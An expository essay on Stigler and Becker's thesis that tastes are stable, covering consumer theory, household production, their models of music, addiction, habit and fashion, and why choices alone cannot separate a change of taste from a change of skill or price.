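# Stable Tastes in Economics and the Explanation of Preference Change

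## What economists mean by tastes, prices and human capital

In economics, a person's tastes are what they ultimately want, as distinct from the prices, income, skill and knowledge that determine how much of it they can get. If a household eats less beef than it did ten years ago, it may have come to like beef less, or beef may have become more expensive. For most of the twentieth century, economists accepted both kinds of explanation but worked mainly on prices and incomes. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* ("there is no disputing about tastes"), George Stigler and Gary Becker (1977) hypothesized that prices and incomes, broadly understood, can account for widespread or persistent behaviour without any change in what people ultimately want. People now face the same choice between explanations when they build AI systems that infer what someone wants from their behaviour.

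Most of the dispute turns on a few ideas from the theory of the consumer.

### Utility and a budget

A utility function assigns a number to every combination of things a person might have, with higher numbers for combinations the person likes better. A budget determines which combinations the person can afford. In the standard model, the person chooses the affordable combination with the highest number.

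Suppose someone has $60 a week for coffee and the cinema. Coffee costs $3, a ticket costs $6, and the person's utility is the number of coffees multiplied by the number of films. The best use of the money is 10 coffees and 5 films, which gives a utility of 50. Buying 12 coffees and 4 films, or 8 coffees and 6 films, would give 48. If the price of coffee rises to $5, the best affordable purchase becomes 6 coffees and 5 films. The person drinks four fewer coffees a week, although the utility function has not changed.

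Coffee drinking can also fall with no change in price. Suppose coffee stays at $3 but the person comes to like films more, so that utility is now coffees to the power 0.3 times films to the power 0.7. The best purchase is then 6 coffees and 7 films. Coffee drinking has again fallen from 10 to 6, but this time because the utility function changed, which is a change of taste in the strict sense.

Only the order of the utility scores has meaning, so squaring a set of positive scores would not change the person's choices. Earlier economists had thought of utility as a quantity of pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), Vilfredo Pareto argued at the start of the twentieth century that nobody could measure this quantity and that social scientists should make do with comparisons. A preference is a comparison in which a person ranks X above Y, and the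 utility function is a compact way to write down the whole ranking.

### Why demand studies carry a clause about tastes

A demand curve gives the quantity of a good that people will buy at each price, "other things the same". The coffee drinker always spends half the budget on coffee, and so buys 10 cups at $3 or 6 cups at $5. These two points lie on the same demand curve only because the utility function did not change when the price did.

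In *The Marshallian Demand Curve*, Friedman (1949) disagreed with his colleagues about what to hold constant along a demand curve. The accepted reading of Alfred Marshall, whose textbook had made the curve standard, held constant buyers' tastes, their money incomes and the price of every other good. Friedman also held tastes constant, but he wanted to use real income instead of money income and to include only the prices of closely related goods.

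Friedman also pointed out that the points on a demand curve are alternatives, things the buyer might do at one moment at different prices, so "other things the same" does not mean the same over time. He noted that an economist who treats twenty years of prices and quantities as points on one curve is assuming that the other things stayed roughly constant over the period, or that the calculation has properly allowed for their changes. The clause "tastes remaining the same" can't be false in the definition of the curve, where it is a stipulation, but in the estimate it is a claim about what happened to a population over twenty years, and it may well be false.

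Applied economists knew this. Brown and Deaton (1972), in *Surveys in Applied Economics*, list stable consumer preferences among the conditions that the study of a single market ideally requires, and they observe that farm staples come closest to meeting them. Hence the early run of studies on wheat and the like, and one in 1907 by the Italian economist Benini that related coffee consumption in Italy to the prices of coffee and sugar. Where the condition looked doubtful, a common remedy was to add the date to the equation:

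log *q* = *a* + *b·t* + *e*·log(real income) + *h*·log(relative price)

Here *q* is the quantity bought per head, *t* is time, and the coefficients *e* and *h* measure how strongly purchases respond to income and to price. The term *b·t* captures any steady drift in purchases that the other terms don't explain. Brown and Deaton call time a "catch-all" that covers new products and shifts in the distribution of income as well as tastes, so *b* reflects the combined effect of these unmeasured changes rather than taste change alone.

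### What choices reveal

Nobody can observe a person's utility function directly, so economists need another way to learn how that person ranks options. In 1938 Paul Samuelson suggested starting from choices. If a person takes X when Y is available, the choice reveals a preference for X over Y. The approach requires choices to be consistent. Under the weak axiom of revealed preference, someone who takes X when Y is available must not take Y and leave X on another occasion when both are available.

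At the original prices, the coffee drinker could have bought 6 coffees and 7 films for exactly $60 but chose 10 coffees and 5 films, which reveals a preference for the second combination. When coffee rises to $5, the same person buys 6 coffees and 5 films. This is consistent with the axiom because the old purchase would now cost $80, more than the budget. The person who became keener on films violates the axiom by switching to 6 coffees and 7 films at unchanged prices, when the old purchase was still affordable.

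Choices that breach the axiom don't strictly reveal a change of taste. The axiom tests whether one ranking could lie behind all the choices, so an observer who applies it to choices made in different weeks has to assume that the ranking stayed the same. Without that assumption, the test can't rule anything out, since any two choices made at different times fit some pair of rankings. If the observer does assume a fixed ranking, a breach means that the person chose inconsistently or that the two occasions differed in some way the observer failed to record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of an unrecorded difference. A guest who can either stay at a friend's house for tea or go home stays for tea. On the next visit, the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine, and the guest goes home. The guest appears to have reversed a preference between tea and going home, but the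 more obvious reading is that the guest still likes tea and has learned something about the friend.

Samuelson originally wanted not just to infer preferences from choices but to define them by choices and dispense with mental states. Economists have mostly not followed him. Ackerman (1997), in *Critiques and Alternatives in Economic Theory*, reports an objection by Amartya Sen. If "preference" means whatever behaviour reveals, then behaviour reveals preferences by definition, and the observer learns nothing from it. If it means what would make the person more comfortable, then behaviour may not reveal preferences, because people also act out of loyalty or belief. Under the first definition, anyone who passes over an option they used to take has changed preferences, whatever the reason, so it is only meaningful to ask whether their *tastes* changed if tastes are something behind the choices.

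### Goods, commodities and shadow prices

So far the utility function has ranked purchases, but people buy goods for what they can get out of them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, whether a person prefers a load of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether they plan to keep warm or build a shelter.

In the mid-1960s Kelvin Lancaster, Richard Muth and Gary Becker each rebuilt consumer theory around the idea that people want goods for what they get from them. According to Ackerman, Lancaster started from the problem that new goods appear constantly, and it is hard to see how a consumer could have ranked them in advance or could redo the whole ranking each time. He proposed that people want characteristics, such as flavour and nutrition from food, or comfortable seating and visible status from a car. A new model of car is then another way of getting characteristics that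 people already wanted.

Becker (1965), in *A Theory of the Allocation of Time*, emphasised time. Seeing a play takes actors, a script, a theatre and an evening that the playgoer could have spent earning money. The full cost of the play is therefore the ticket price plus the value of that time. Becker treated the household as a "small factory" that combines bought goods with its members' time to make the things they enjoy. He and Robert Michael restated the theory in 1973. *Education and consumption* follows their formulation and gives good health as an example of what a household makes.

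Becker called these home-made things commodities, meaning what people finally enjoy, such as a meal, a night's sleep or a feeling of health. He called what the shop sells a "market good". Ackerman suggests that readers need a dictionary to translate Becker's terms. In ordinary English, a commodity is something like wheat or copper.

In symbols, following Stigler and Becker, the household maximises

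U = U(Z₁, …, Zₘ), where each Zᵢ = fᵢ(goods, time, human capital, other inputs).

The Z's are the commodities, and each f is a "production function" that gives how much of a commodity the household gets from its inputs. Human capital is the stock of skill, training and knowledge that makes a person's time more productive. Economists first used the idea to study schooling. Becker argued that the main private cost of schooling is the wages a student gives up. He later described the subject, in his *Nobel Lecture*, as covering productivity in "market and nonmarket situations", so it includes skill at cooking as well as skill at a paid job.

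No shop sells commodities, so they have no market price. They do have a cost, and economists call the cost of making one more unit the shadow price. When doubling all the goods and hours would double the output, it is simply

shadow price = (goods per unit × their prices) + (hours per unit × value of an hour).

Skill enters by changing how many goods and hours a unit takes.

Suppose a person can cook dinner with $6 of ingredients or order a takeaway of the same quality for $25. The person earns $20 an hour and could work more hours. A beginner takes an hour and a half to cook the dinner, so it costs 6 + 30 = $36, and the beginner orders in. After a year of practice, the same dish takes half an hour and costs 6 + 10 = $16, so the person cooks. The wage and the prices of groceries and takeaways haven't changed. A friend would probably say that this person has developed a taste for cooking.

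The friend is right if the utility function ranks purchases. The person used to buy the takeaway when they could afford groceries and now does the reverse at the same prices, which violates the weak axiom unless the ranking changed. If the utility function ranks commodities, the person wanted a decent dinner all along and the cost of making one fell. So whether we say tastes changed depends partly on what the theorist assumes tastes rank. It also depends on the recipe, which is hard to observe. I stipulated the cooking times here, but an economist studying real households would have to estimate them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that household production functions are very difficult to determine.

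### Who was supposed to study tastes

Before 1977 most economists did not try to explain tastes. In Stigler and Becker's unkind description, economists whose explanation came down to a difference in tastes handed the problem over to "whoever studies and explains tastes", and they suggest psychologists, anthropologists and phrenologists. Stigler and Becker were arguing for a different approach, but Ackerman, who has little sympathy with it, likewise says that conventional theory by definition left the nature of desire to other disciplines. Albert and Hahnel, in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, add that nobody denied that tastes change, but that economists disagreed about whether they should study the change. They cite Friedman as a defender of the view that they should not.

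Some economists did think the causes of tastes were worth knowing about. Marshall touched on them when he discussed music. He taught the law that each further unit of a good adds less to a person's satisfaction than the one before, but music seems to be an exception. The more good music a man hears, he wrote, "the stronger is his taste for it likely to become". He kept the law by restricting it to a period too short for the man's character or tastes to change. John Kenneth Galbraith, writing about the affluent United States in the 1950s, held that advertising shapes what consumers want. Others built models in which people imitate their neighbours or form habits. All of them thought tastes were partly a product of what people hear, see and do, so that an economist who takes tastes as given leaves something out.

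Each year, Marshall's concertgoer hears more good music and wants more of it. His taste may have grown, as Marshall thought, or he may have learned how to listen, so that a concert now gives him more of something he always wanted. He would attend the same concerts in either case, and he might not know himself which explanation is right. The change in his behaviour therefore does not show whether his tastes changed.

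## How Stigler and Becker explain changed behaviour with unchanged tastes

Stigler and Becker first took up the case of Marshall's concertgoer and concluded that his tastes had not changed. They argued that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people", and compared them to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and look the same to everybody.

Dabbs (2021), in *Virtue Non Est Disputandum?*, illustrates the claim that people have similar tastes with a heating example from one of Becker's textbooks. People in cold places buy more fuel, insulation and warm clothing than people in warm places. Nobody concludes that they are especially fond of fuel, because both groups want a comfortable room and it takes more fuel to get one in a cold climate. Becker had already approached crime in a similar way in the 1960s. In his Nobel Lecture, he recalled that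 he had no sympathy for the idea that criminals have radically different motives from everyone else. He asked instead what they stood to gain from crime compared with legal work, and how likely they were to end up in prison.

Stigler and Becker didn't think they could prove the thesis directly, because it is a claim about the world and not a proposition in logic. They listed questions they could not answer, such as why so few Jews farm and why polygynous societies are now so rare, and admitted that a reader could quickly add a dozen more. Instead they offered "proof by accomplishment". They would take kinds of behaviour that most people regard as clear evidence of changing tastes, show that fixed tastes could account for them, and show that economists could learn something from the new account. They chose addiction, habit, advertising and fashion. In their view, advertising changes what a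 good seems to deliver for the money and leaves the buyer's wants alone. Success in four cases can't show that tastes never change, but it is some evidence for the thesis, because economists had assumed that they needed a change of taste to explain these cases.

### Music

The concertgoer's utility function is

U = U(M, Z)

where M is the amount of music appreciation he enjoys and Z stands for all the other commodities he enjoys. This function never changes. He makes the appreciation himself:

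M = M(t, K)

Here t is the time he gives to music and K is his "music capital", the training and experience that help him appreciate it. His appreciation rises with both, and an hour of music adds more to it when K is larger. Music capital is an example of what Stigler and Becker call consumption capital, a stock of skill or habit that builds up through past consumption and education and changes what a person gets from a good.

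His capital at age j depends on his past:

K at age j = g(M at age j−1, M at age j−2, …, E)

E is his education and other human capital, and g is the rule that turns past appreciation and E into present skill. When past appreciation adds to this skill, Stigler and Becker call the commodity beneficially addictive.

The listener does best by consuming each commodity up to the point where

MU(M) / MU(Z) = π(M) / π(Z)

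MU is marginal utility, the extra satisfaction from one more unit, and π is the shadow price. If music appreciation becomes cheaper relative to everything else, he will consume more of it. Its shadow price at age j is

π = w/MP − A

where w is the value of an hour and MP is the extra appreciation that an extra hour produces at that age. The term w/MP is therefore the cost in time of one more unit. A is the value of the time that this unit will save him in later years because it has made him a better listener.

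Suppose a beginner's time is worth $20 an hour and he gets one unit of appreciation from an hour of listening. That unit costs him $20 of time. But if he also learns enough in that hour to save a quarter of an hour next year, the saving is worth slightly less than $5 today because of interest, so the true price of the unit is just over $15. Some years later, he gets two units from each hour, and each unit costs him $10 of time.

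As the listener ages, his growing skill lowers w/MP, which lowers the price. But the saving A also shrinks towards zero, because he has fewer years left in which to use what he learns, and this raises the price. Stigler and Becker expect the growth of skill to matter more when he is young, so the price falls and he consumes more appreciation. Late in life he has little reason to maintain his skill, so it may decline and the price may rise. They infer that the addiction to music may be stronger at younger ages. Since education also adds to this skill, the same model can explain why educated people listen to more "good" music, which Stigler and Becker define, apparently in jest, as music that educated people like.

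The argument so far concerns appreciation, but an observer sees only hours of listening. A skilled listener needs fewer hours for the same appreciation, so he might go to fewer concerts. Whether he does depends on the price elasticity of his demand for appreciation, the percentage by which the quantity rises when the price falls by 1 percent. Economists call demand elastic when this number is above 1 and inelastic when it is below 1.

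Leave out the saving A, and let the beginner listen for two hours a week. When his skill doubles, the price of a unit falls from $20 to $10. If the elasticity is 2, he goes from 2 units to 8, which takes him four hours. If it is one half, he goes from 2 units to about 2.8, which takes him less than an hour and a half. With a constant elasticity ε, the general formula is

hours = c · w^(−ε) · s^(ε−1)

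where s is units of appreciation per hour and c is a constant. Hours rise with skill only if ε is greater than 1. So fixed tastes reproduce Marshall's observation only if the listener's demand for appreciation is elastic. Stigler and Becker expected many readers to find this surprising, since people tend to associate addiction with demand that does not respond to price.

### Heroin

To get from music to heroin, they change the sign of one effect. The commodity is now euphoria, which the user produces with heroin, and each unit of euphoria reduces his "euphoric capital", so that later doses give him less. The shadow price becomes

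π = (cost of the inputs for one more unit) + A

where A is now the value of the extra inputs that the unit will make him need later. As his capital wears away, euphoria becomes more expensive and he consumes less of it.

He may still use more heroin. The formula for hours of music also gives doses of heroin, with the price of a dose in place of w and s standing for euphoria per dose. Here s is falling, so doses rise if ε is *less* than 1. Suppose a user takes 10 doses a week and gets 10 units of euphoria, and after a year each dose gives only half a unit. The price of euphoria has doubled. With an elasticity of one half, he cuts back to about 7 units of euphoria, which now take about 14 doses. With an elasticity of 2, he cuts back to 2.5 units and needs only 5 doses. A user with inelastic demand therefore takes more of the drug over time and enjoys it less, though his utility function stays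 the same.

In Stigler and Becker's model, the user's fixed tastes make his demand for euphoria inelastic from the start, and this is why his use grows with exposure. The usual explanation runs the other way, with the addict paying whatever the dealer asks because he is hooked. Stigler and Becker's conclusion follows from the algebra, given that they define addiction as growth in use with exposure. But someone who means by addiction that the drug has changed how badly the user wants it is rejecting the fixed utility function, and the algebra can't settle that disagreement.

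Sometimes people use more of a good the longer they have used it, but it isn't clear whether the addiction is harmful or beneficial in Stigler and Becker's sense. Stigler and Becker conclude that a high elasticity of demand suggests a beneficial addiction and a low one a harmful addiction. Economists can estimate the elasticity separately, from how people respond when the price of the inputs changes. The elasticity also matters for policy. A tax on a harmfully addictive good, or the imprisonment of its dealers, would reduce addicts' use only a little and would mostly take resources from them, whereas a tax on a beneficially addictive good would mostly reduce consumption.

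The same reasoning led them to a claim about welfare. A user who foresees the damage counts A as part of the price from the beginning. He will therefore take less heroin when young, and foresight alone may lead him to take none. If he uses it anyway, he is better off than he would be if somebody prevented him, since he could have abstained and chose not to. A technology that reduced the later harm (they tentatively suggest methadone) would make him better off still. They use "harmful" only for the loss of capital, without implying anything about whether the user is unwise.

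The welfare claim depends on the user foreseeing the consequences accurately. A user who estimates A, the future cost of present use, at half its true value underestimates the full price of euphoria and takes too much, and he might well be better off if someone stopped him. Becker and Kevin Murphy later developed the assumption of foresight into a full theory, the rational addiction model of 1988.

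The claim that tastes are similar among people is less convincing here. If everyone has the same utility function, it is unclear why one person becomes an addict and another never starts. The elasticity can vary along a single demand curve, so people with the same tastes but different incomes, prices or stocks of capital might respond differently. Stigler and Becker did not work this out, and wrote that they would welcome an explanation, from any discipline, of why some people end up addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

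### Habit and the cost of deciding

John Stuart Mill held that rulers act partly on the habits and inherited maxims of their community, even against their private interests. Stigler and Becker replied that such habits result from past investment in knowledge and skill. Making a decision takes information and effort, so a person who always buys from the same shop may be saving both.

They put this into a small model. A consumer buys one unit of a good in each period. Finding the best price costs C in time and trouble. After a search, the price the consumer pays at the chosen shop creeps up at a rate δ per purchase, because the information goes out of date. If the consumer searches once every r purchases, the cost per purchase is approximately

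p · (1 + (r − 1)δ/2) + C/r

where p is the price just after a search. The first term grows with r, because stale information costs money. The second term shrinks, because the cost of a search is spread over more purchases. The sum is lowest when

r = √(2C / δp)

If a shopper spends $20 a week on a good, each search takes $10 worth of time and the price drifts up by 1 percent a week, the best interval between searches is r = √(20/0.2) = 10 weeks. This costs about $21.90 a week, against $30 for searching every week. In nine weeks out of ten the shopper appears to be buying out of habit. If the weekly purchase were $2,000 and nothing else changed, r would be 1 and the shopper would search every week. The model therefore implies that people form habits mostly for purchases that are small relative to the cost of searching. An appeal to "custom" does not imply this.

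It also follows that people will often ignore a temporary change in prices, since it isn't worth discarding knowledge and skills that will soon be useful again. When the change is permanent, the young usually adapt more than the old. On Stigler and Becker's account, young and old may want the same things, but the young have more time to recover an investment. If a new way of working costs $10,000 to learn and brings in an extra $1,000 a year, it pays for someone with forty working years left and not for someone with five. Older people also have skills suited to the old conditions, and lose them only slowly. The more common explanation is that the young are more easily attracted by novelty. An observer who sees only that old people change less can't tell whether Stigler and Becker are right or a taste for the familiar strengthens with age. But if Stigler and Becker are right, the old should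 respond about as quickly as the young to a change that requires no new skill.

### Fashion

Fashion seems to be the hardest case for stable tastes, and Stigler and Becker called their comments on it tentative. They suggested that people who buy a new style want social distinction, a desire as stable as their others. Clothes are an input to that distinction and stop providing it once everyone has them. This would explain why fashion is strongest in things that other people see and that do not last long. Pistons, for example, have no fashions, and furniture follows fashion more than houses do.

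They write a person's distinction as

R = D + h

where D is what the social environment contributes and h is what the person adds by dressing well, giving to approved charities or choosing a prestigious occupation. Suppose D is 80 and h is 20. Someone who gets richer and wants 10 percent more distinction must go from 100 to 110, and if the environment has not changed, all of the increase has to come from h, which rises by half. So fashion can look like a luxury even if the desire for distinction grows no faster than income. (This needs D to be positive. If a person's surroundings count against them, with D at −20 and h at 120, the same 10 percent takes an increase of only about 8 percent in h.)

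Distinction is scarce, so when some people spend more on it, others have less and must spend more to keep up. Stigler and Becker use this to explain why people feel forced to follow fashion. They also expect rich countries to be more concerned with fashion than poor ones for this reason, even if tastes are the same in both. Their model explains how much people spend on being in fashion, but not what is in fashion. They say that style requires a subtle prediction of which novelties others will approve, but they don't explain why others approve of them.

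### Why time preference should be zero

In a footnote to the music model, Stigler and Becker argue that if tastes are stable, people should have no time preference, meaning they should not care less about a satisfaction merely because it lies in the future. Suppose someone discounts the future at 10 percent a year. In 1977, they give a dinner in 1984 about half the weight of a dinner today. In 1983, they give it a weight of about 0.91. Their taste for 1984 dinners has grown only because 1984 is closer, which contradicts the thesis that tastes are stable.

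Another economist might reply that nothing important has changed, because at a constant discount rate a 1984 dinner always counts for 10 percent more than a 1985 dinner, so a plan that looked best in 1977 still looks best in 1983. Stigler and Becker took the stricter line in principle, but they assumed a discount rate in the music model "for simplicity". They also said that they knew of no significant behaviour that time preference had helped explain, and that with more space they would argue that it makes it harder to explain how people spread work and consumption over their lives. Even with zero time preference, a saving next year is worth less than the same saving now, because money earns interest.

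### Personal and social capital

Stigler and Becker ended by claiming that assuming people's tastes differ had not helped to explain any significant behaviour. This is odd coming from Becker, whose first book, in 1957, explained low wages for black workers partly by "tastes for discrimination" that varied among employers, workers and customers. In his 1992 Nobel Lecture, he still presented that work as a model of the economic approach, and said that a much richer set of values and preferences drives behaviour than economists had allowed. He counted work habits, smoking and heavy drinking as human capital, and wrote that investing or disinvesting in such capital often alters "the very nature of a person". He and Stigler had introduced consumption capital in 1977 to avoid saying that the person had changed.

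Becker (1996) gave the full restatement in *Accounting for Tastes*, which sorts the influences of the past into two stocks. Altman (2018) quotes the definitions in *Extending the theoretical lenses of behavioral economics*. Personal capital, P, consists of a person's past consumption and other experiences that affect their present and future utility. Social capital, S, is the influence of past actions by peers and others in the person's network. Next year's stock of each is this year's addition plus what remains of the old stock after decay. People have less control over S than over P, because S depends largely on other people's choices.

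Both stocks now go inside the utility function:

U = u(x, P, S)

where x is what the person consumes today. In the ordinary theory, utility depends on x alone. Becker objected, in a passage that Altman quotes, that this makes preferences independent of the past and of what anyone else does. With P in the function, someone who ran regularly last year may get more from a run today. If the function covers only running and television, it changes whenever P or S changes. The function that covers running, television, P and S together stays fixed, and this is the "extended" utility function. Altman takes it to be what Becker meant by "metapreferences", which he assumed to be identical for everybody, though Altman also finds Becker not always clear on the point. So both claims of 1977 survive, but only for this larger function.

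The step from the 1977 model to the 1996 one is mathematically small. Substituting the listener's production function into his utility function turns U(M(t, K), Z) into a function of t, K and Z. The listener still attends exactly the same concerts. But in 1977 Stigler and Becker had to name a commodity, such as appreciation or euphoria, and say how capital helped to produce it. In 1996 Becker could let the past affect satisfaction directly, which makes it easier to include habits for which a production function seems forced. According to Dabbs, Becker's examples include heroin, jogging, Corn Flakes, telling lies and intimacy with a lover.

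Dabbs, who writes about virtue, shows why it matters where the capital enters the model. He first treats virtue as a skill that makes good works easier, so that someone who has often delivered meals to housebound people finds it less trouble to do so again. He then notes that one can put virtue directly into the utility function, for a person who values it for its own sake.

The thesis of 1977 works only if an economist can keep preferences apart from prices and incomes. In his 1996 restatement, however, Becker wrote that preferences and constraints "no longer have independent influences on behavior", because the capital stocks are constraints that work through preferences. If a man drinks more because he has drunk a lot before, his preferences and his constraints have changed together, and it makes little sense to ask which of them is responsible. Dabbs reads the 1996 book as conceding that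 the approach of 1977 was unsatisfactory because tastes are too important to ignore. Becker also came to use "tastes" for something that upbringing can form, as when he included the influence of parents on "the tastes of children" in his list of what a theory of preferences should cover.

He still held that people look ahead, maximise and choose consistently, and that economists should look for the experiences behind a puzzling choice before calling it irrational. He argued that childhood and other people's attitudes often constrain people more than errors of perception do. Altman thinks the two capital stocks would be worth keeping even without the assumption that people look ahead. In that case, people could come to regret how their past had shaped them.

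In one of Becker's examples, parents deciding whether to take their children to church consider how it will affect the children's religiosity later on. Dabbs follows such a child into adulthood. Years of services and Sunday school have built up a stock of "religious capital", but the adult stops attending, the stock runs down, and an hour in church gives less than it used to. Under the 1977 thesis, the adult's tastes are the same and only the cost of getting something out of church has risen. The parents would probably say instead that their child has lost interest in religion. By 1996 Becker could agree with them about the child's preference between church and a Sunday morning at home, while holding that the extended utility function behind it had not changed.

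## Why choices alone cannot decide, and the case for a tie-breaking rule

Becker and the parents would predict the same church attendance on Sundays but still disagree about whether the grown child had lost interest in religion. A numerical example shows that this kind of disagreement can persist however much evidence we have about what people choose.

### Ten hours of music and other things

A person has 10 free hours a week and divides them between music, which gets m hours, and other pursuits, which get z hours. Suppose the person chooses the split that maximises

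b√m + √z

Because of the square roots, each extra hour of either activity adds less than the one before. The number b measures how much the person likes music. At the best split, the last hour of music adds exactly as much as the last hour of anything else, and this happens when

m/z = b²

If b is 0.5, music gets a quarter as much time as the other pursuits, so the person listens for 2 hours and does other things for 8. If b rises to 1, the person spends 5 hours on each. The utility function has changed, so this is a change of taste.

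Now take a person whose utility function never changes but who becomes a better listener. An hour of music gives this person S units of appreciation, where S is the person's skill, and the person maximises

√(Sm) + √z

The best split is now m/z = S. When S is 0.25, the person listens for 2 hours. If practice raises S to 1, the person listens for 5 hours. A unit of appreciation then takes one hour instead of four, so its shadow price falls by three quarters.

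An economist who sees only the hours might try to separate the two explanations by changing the price of music. Suppose the concert hall starts to charge, and the person has to work to earn the fee, so that each hour of music uses up p hours in total. At p = 2, for example, an hour of listening takes a further hour of work. The best split is then

m/z = b²/p² if tastes changed, and m/z = S/p² if skill grew.

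Both b² and S rose from 0.25 to 1, so the two formulas give the same answer at every price. At p = 2, either person would have listened for a little over half an hour before the change and for an hour and forty minutes after it. Giving the person more free time would not help distinguish the two explanations, because the ratio does not depend on total free time.

No price experiment could distinguish the two explanations when b equals √S. Since √(Sm) equals √S times √m, the two utility functions then assign the same number to every possible split. Economists call two explanations observationally equivalent when they predict exactly the same observable choices.

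The person's beliefs might also have changed while taste and skill stayed the same. Suppose the person maximises √(qm) + √z, where q is the quality they expect from an hour of music. If a glowing review raises q from 0.25 to 1, listening again goes from 2 hours to 5. The review may be wrong, and Stigler and Becker allow for this in their model of advertising, where the household's knowledge may be "real or fancied". A person who believes a false review and a person who has learned to listen would divide their time the same way at every price, although only the second gets more out of an hour.

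Stigler and Becker came close to stating the equivalence. They described the ordinary view of addiction as the claim that a good's marginal utility rises because tastes shift towards it. A page later they restated their own view of music as the claim that the marginal utility of an hour of listening rises because the listener has more music capital. Both sides therefore agree that the hour has become worth more to the listener, but disagree about whether to call the cause a taste.

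### What could separate taste from skill

The most direct approach is to measure the skill. To see how much a measurement could tell us, replace the square roots with a more general function, in which a number σ gives the percentage by which m/z falls when the price of music rises by 1 percent. (With square roots, σ is 2.) The best splits become

m/z = b^σ/p^σ if tastes changed, and m/z = S^(σ−1)/p^σ if skill grew.

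An economist can estimate σ by varying the price, as with the elasticity of demand for appreciation. In the example, m/z quadrupled. If skill explains the change and σ is 2, skill (S) must also have quadrupled. If σ is one half, S must have fallen to a sixteenth of its old value, making the person a far worse listener. If σ is 1, as it was for the coffee drinker who always spent half the budget on coffee, no change in S could have affected the hours. Written this way, the skill explanation, unlike the taste explanation, has a consequence that somebody could check by timing or testing the listener.

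This works better for cooking, where one can count dinners and time the cook, than for music. In *Gary Becker's Contributions to Family and Household Economics*, a critical assessment, Pollak (2002) points out that we can measure the hours a person spends at a play or asleep. Music appreciation and "pleasures of the senses" seem to him to be utilities, numbers that represent how a person ranks things, rather than outputs of a production process. A music teacher could establish that a pupil now recognises more pieces, but not that the pupil gets four times as much appreciation from an hour. Pollak and Wachter had argued in 1975 that economists who treat such numbers as outputs confuse tastes with technology.

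Even a good measurement of skill would not rule out a change of taste. Someone who comes to like music more will listen more, and will probably become a more skilled listener. Skill would then rise with listening time without having caused the increase.

Evidence that people plan ahead could also help decide between the two explanations. If the hall announces that it will close for good next year, a listener who goes partly to build up skill for later has less reason to go and should cut back before then, while one whose taste is simply drifting upwards should carry on until the last concert. Becker and Murphy's rational addiction model relies on evidence of this kind. But people can also plan around changes in their tastes, as when someone refuses a first cigarette for fear of coming to crave them.

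### Tastes that grow by a rule

The economist can also restrict how capital grows. A rule simpler than the one in Stigler and Becker, with hours in place of past appreciation, is enough here:

S next year = ½ × S this year + m/10

Half of the person's skill, S, fades each year, and each weekly hour of listening adds a tenth of a unit. If the person starts at S = 0.25 and always chooses the best split for the current year alone, weekly listening rises from 2.0 hours to 2.5, 2.9, 3.3 and so on, approaching 5.

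This rule could turn out to be false. Suppose the hall closes for a year after the person has settled at 5 hours. With no listening, S falls from 1 to 0.5, so under the rule the person should go for about 3.3 hours when the hall reopens and then gradually return to 5. If the person goes straight back to 5 hours, the rule is wrong.

Nothing in the rule requires S to be a skill, though. Replace it with

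b² next year = ½ × b² this year + m/10

and the person's liking for music now grows with exposure and fades without it. The hours are the same in every year, including the year after the closure. Economists call a model of this type, in which present preferences depend on past consumption, a habit-formation model. Pollak, who describes himself as a long-standing critic of the view that preferences are fixed, has been proposing and estimating such models since 1970, so they were available to economists well before *De Gustibus* appeared.

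*Reflections on the Cultivation of Taste* explicitly models changing tastes, yet it reaches one of Stigler and Becker's own results. Starting from Lancaster's idea that people want the characteristics of goods, it concludes that cultivating a taste raises consumption if the underlying demand for the characteristic is elastic. Stigler and Becker needed the same condition for skill to raise hours of listening. The essay adds that there may then be more than one level of consumption at which a person could settle. This might explain why a population divides into fans and non-fans, or why one country drinks tea and another coffee. The changing-tastes model thus offers a partial explanation for differences that Stigler and Becker left unexplained.

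### The argument for the rule

If choices often leave a tie, economists need some other reason to prefer one explanation. The case for holding tastes fixed, put as an argument, goes like this:

1. When behaviour changes, people's choices often fit a change in tastes and a change in prices, income, information or capital equally well.
2. An explanation that holds tastes fixed constrains the theory more than an explanation that lets them change.
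3. When the evidence leaves a tie, economists should adopt the more productive explanation, and the more constrained one is more productive.

They should therefore credit the change to prices, income, information or capital. This is the stable-tastes convention.

Stigler and Becker do not set the argument out in this form, but they supply its parts. They write that the choice between the two views must rest on "their comparative analytical productivities". The stable-tastes view requires an economist to keep searching for a change in price or income instead of ending the search by citing a change of taste. Tastes bring "endless degrees of freedom", while prices and incomes are subject to the law of demand, under which people buy less of a thing when its price rises. In their view, economists had been using differences in tastes as a crutch when an analysis got stuck.

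*Accounting for Changing Tastes* (Jacobs 2016), a survey of theories of preference change, contains a case in which this advice looks right, although the survey uses it to show that prices and income are not enough to explain choices. A person chooses winter boots over ice cream in January and ice cream over boots in July, with no change in prices or income. An economist could say that the person's taste for ice cream collapses every autumn, or that the person always wants to be comfortable and the weather changes what that requires. The second account implies that the person will buy fewer boots in a mild winter and none after moving to the tropics. To get these predictions from the first account, the economist has to add a rule that links tastes to temperature, and then temperature explains the change in choices.

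The case is easy because anyone can read a thermometer. Nobody has an instrument that reads music capital.

### A fact, a piece of advice or a convention

Economists who accept the argument may still disagree about what it claims. Stigler and Becker first present the thesis as a claim about people, that what they ultimately want hardly changes, which is either true or false. In the conclusion of the same article, however, they call their hypothesis trivial because it "merely asserts that we should apply standard economic logic as extensively as possible". This second version is advice to economists, not a factual claim about what people want, and it can be good advice for studying fuel bills but bad advice for studying religion.

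Jacobs holds that, strictly speaking, the stability of preferences is "a matter of definition". When behaviour changes, an economist can say that the utility function changed, or can find something else that changed over the same period and include it in the function, which then stays fixed. An economist who finds nothing can always suppose that some unobserved factor changed. On this view, the thesis that preferences are stable is a convention, like measuring longitude from Greenwich, which geographers could give up without any new discovery.

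Whether Becker's later work abandoned stable preferences depends on how they are defined. According to Pollak, Becker listed stable preferences in 1976 as one of three foundations of the economic approach, with maximising behaviour and market equilibrium, but later stopped regarding them as a foundation. Pollak describes Becker's 1988 article with Murphy and his 1996 book as rejecting stable preferences. But in the 1996 book Becker kept an extended utility function fixed. Both accounts are accurate, because Pollak is referring to a person's ranking of goods, which changes, and Becker to the extended function, which does not.

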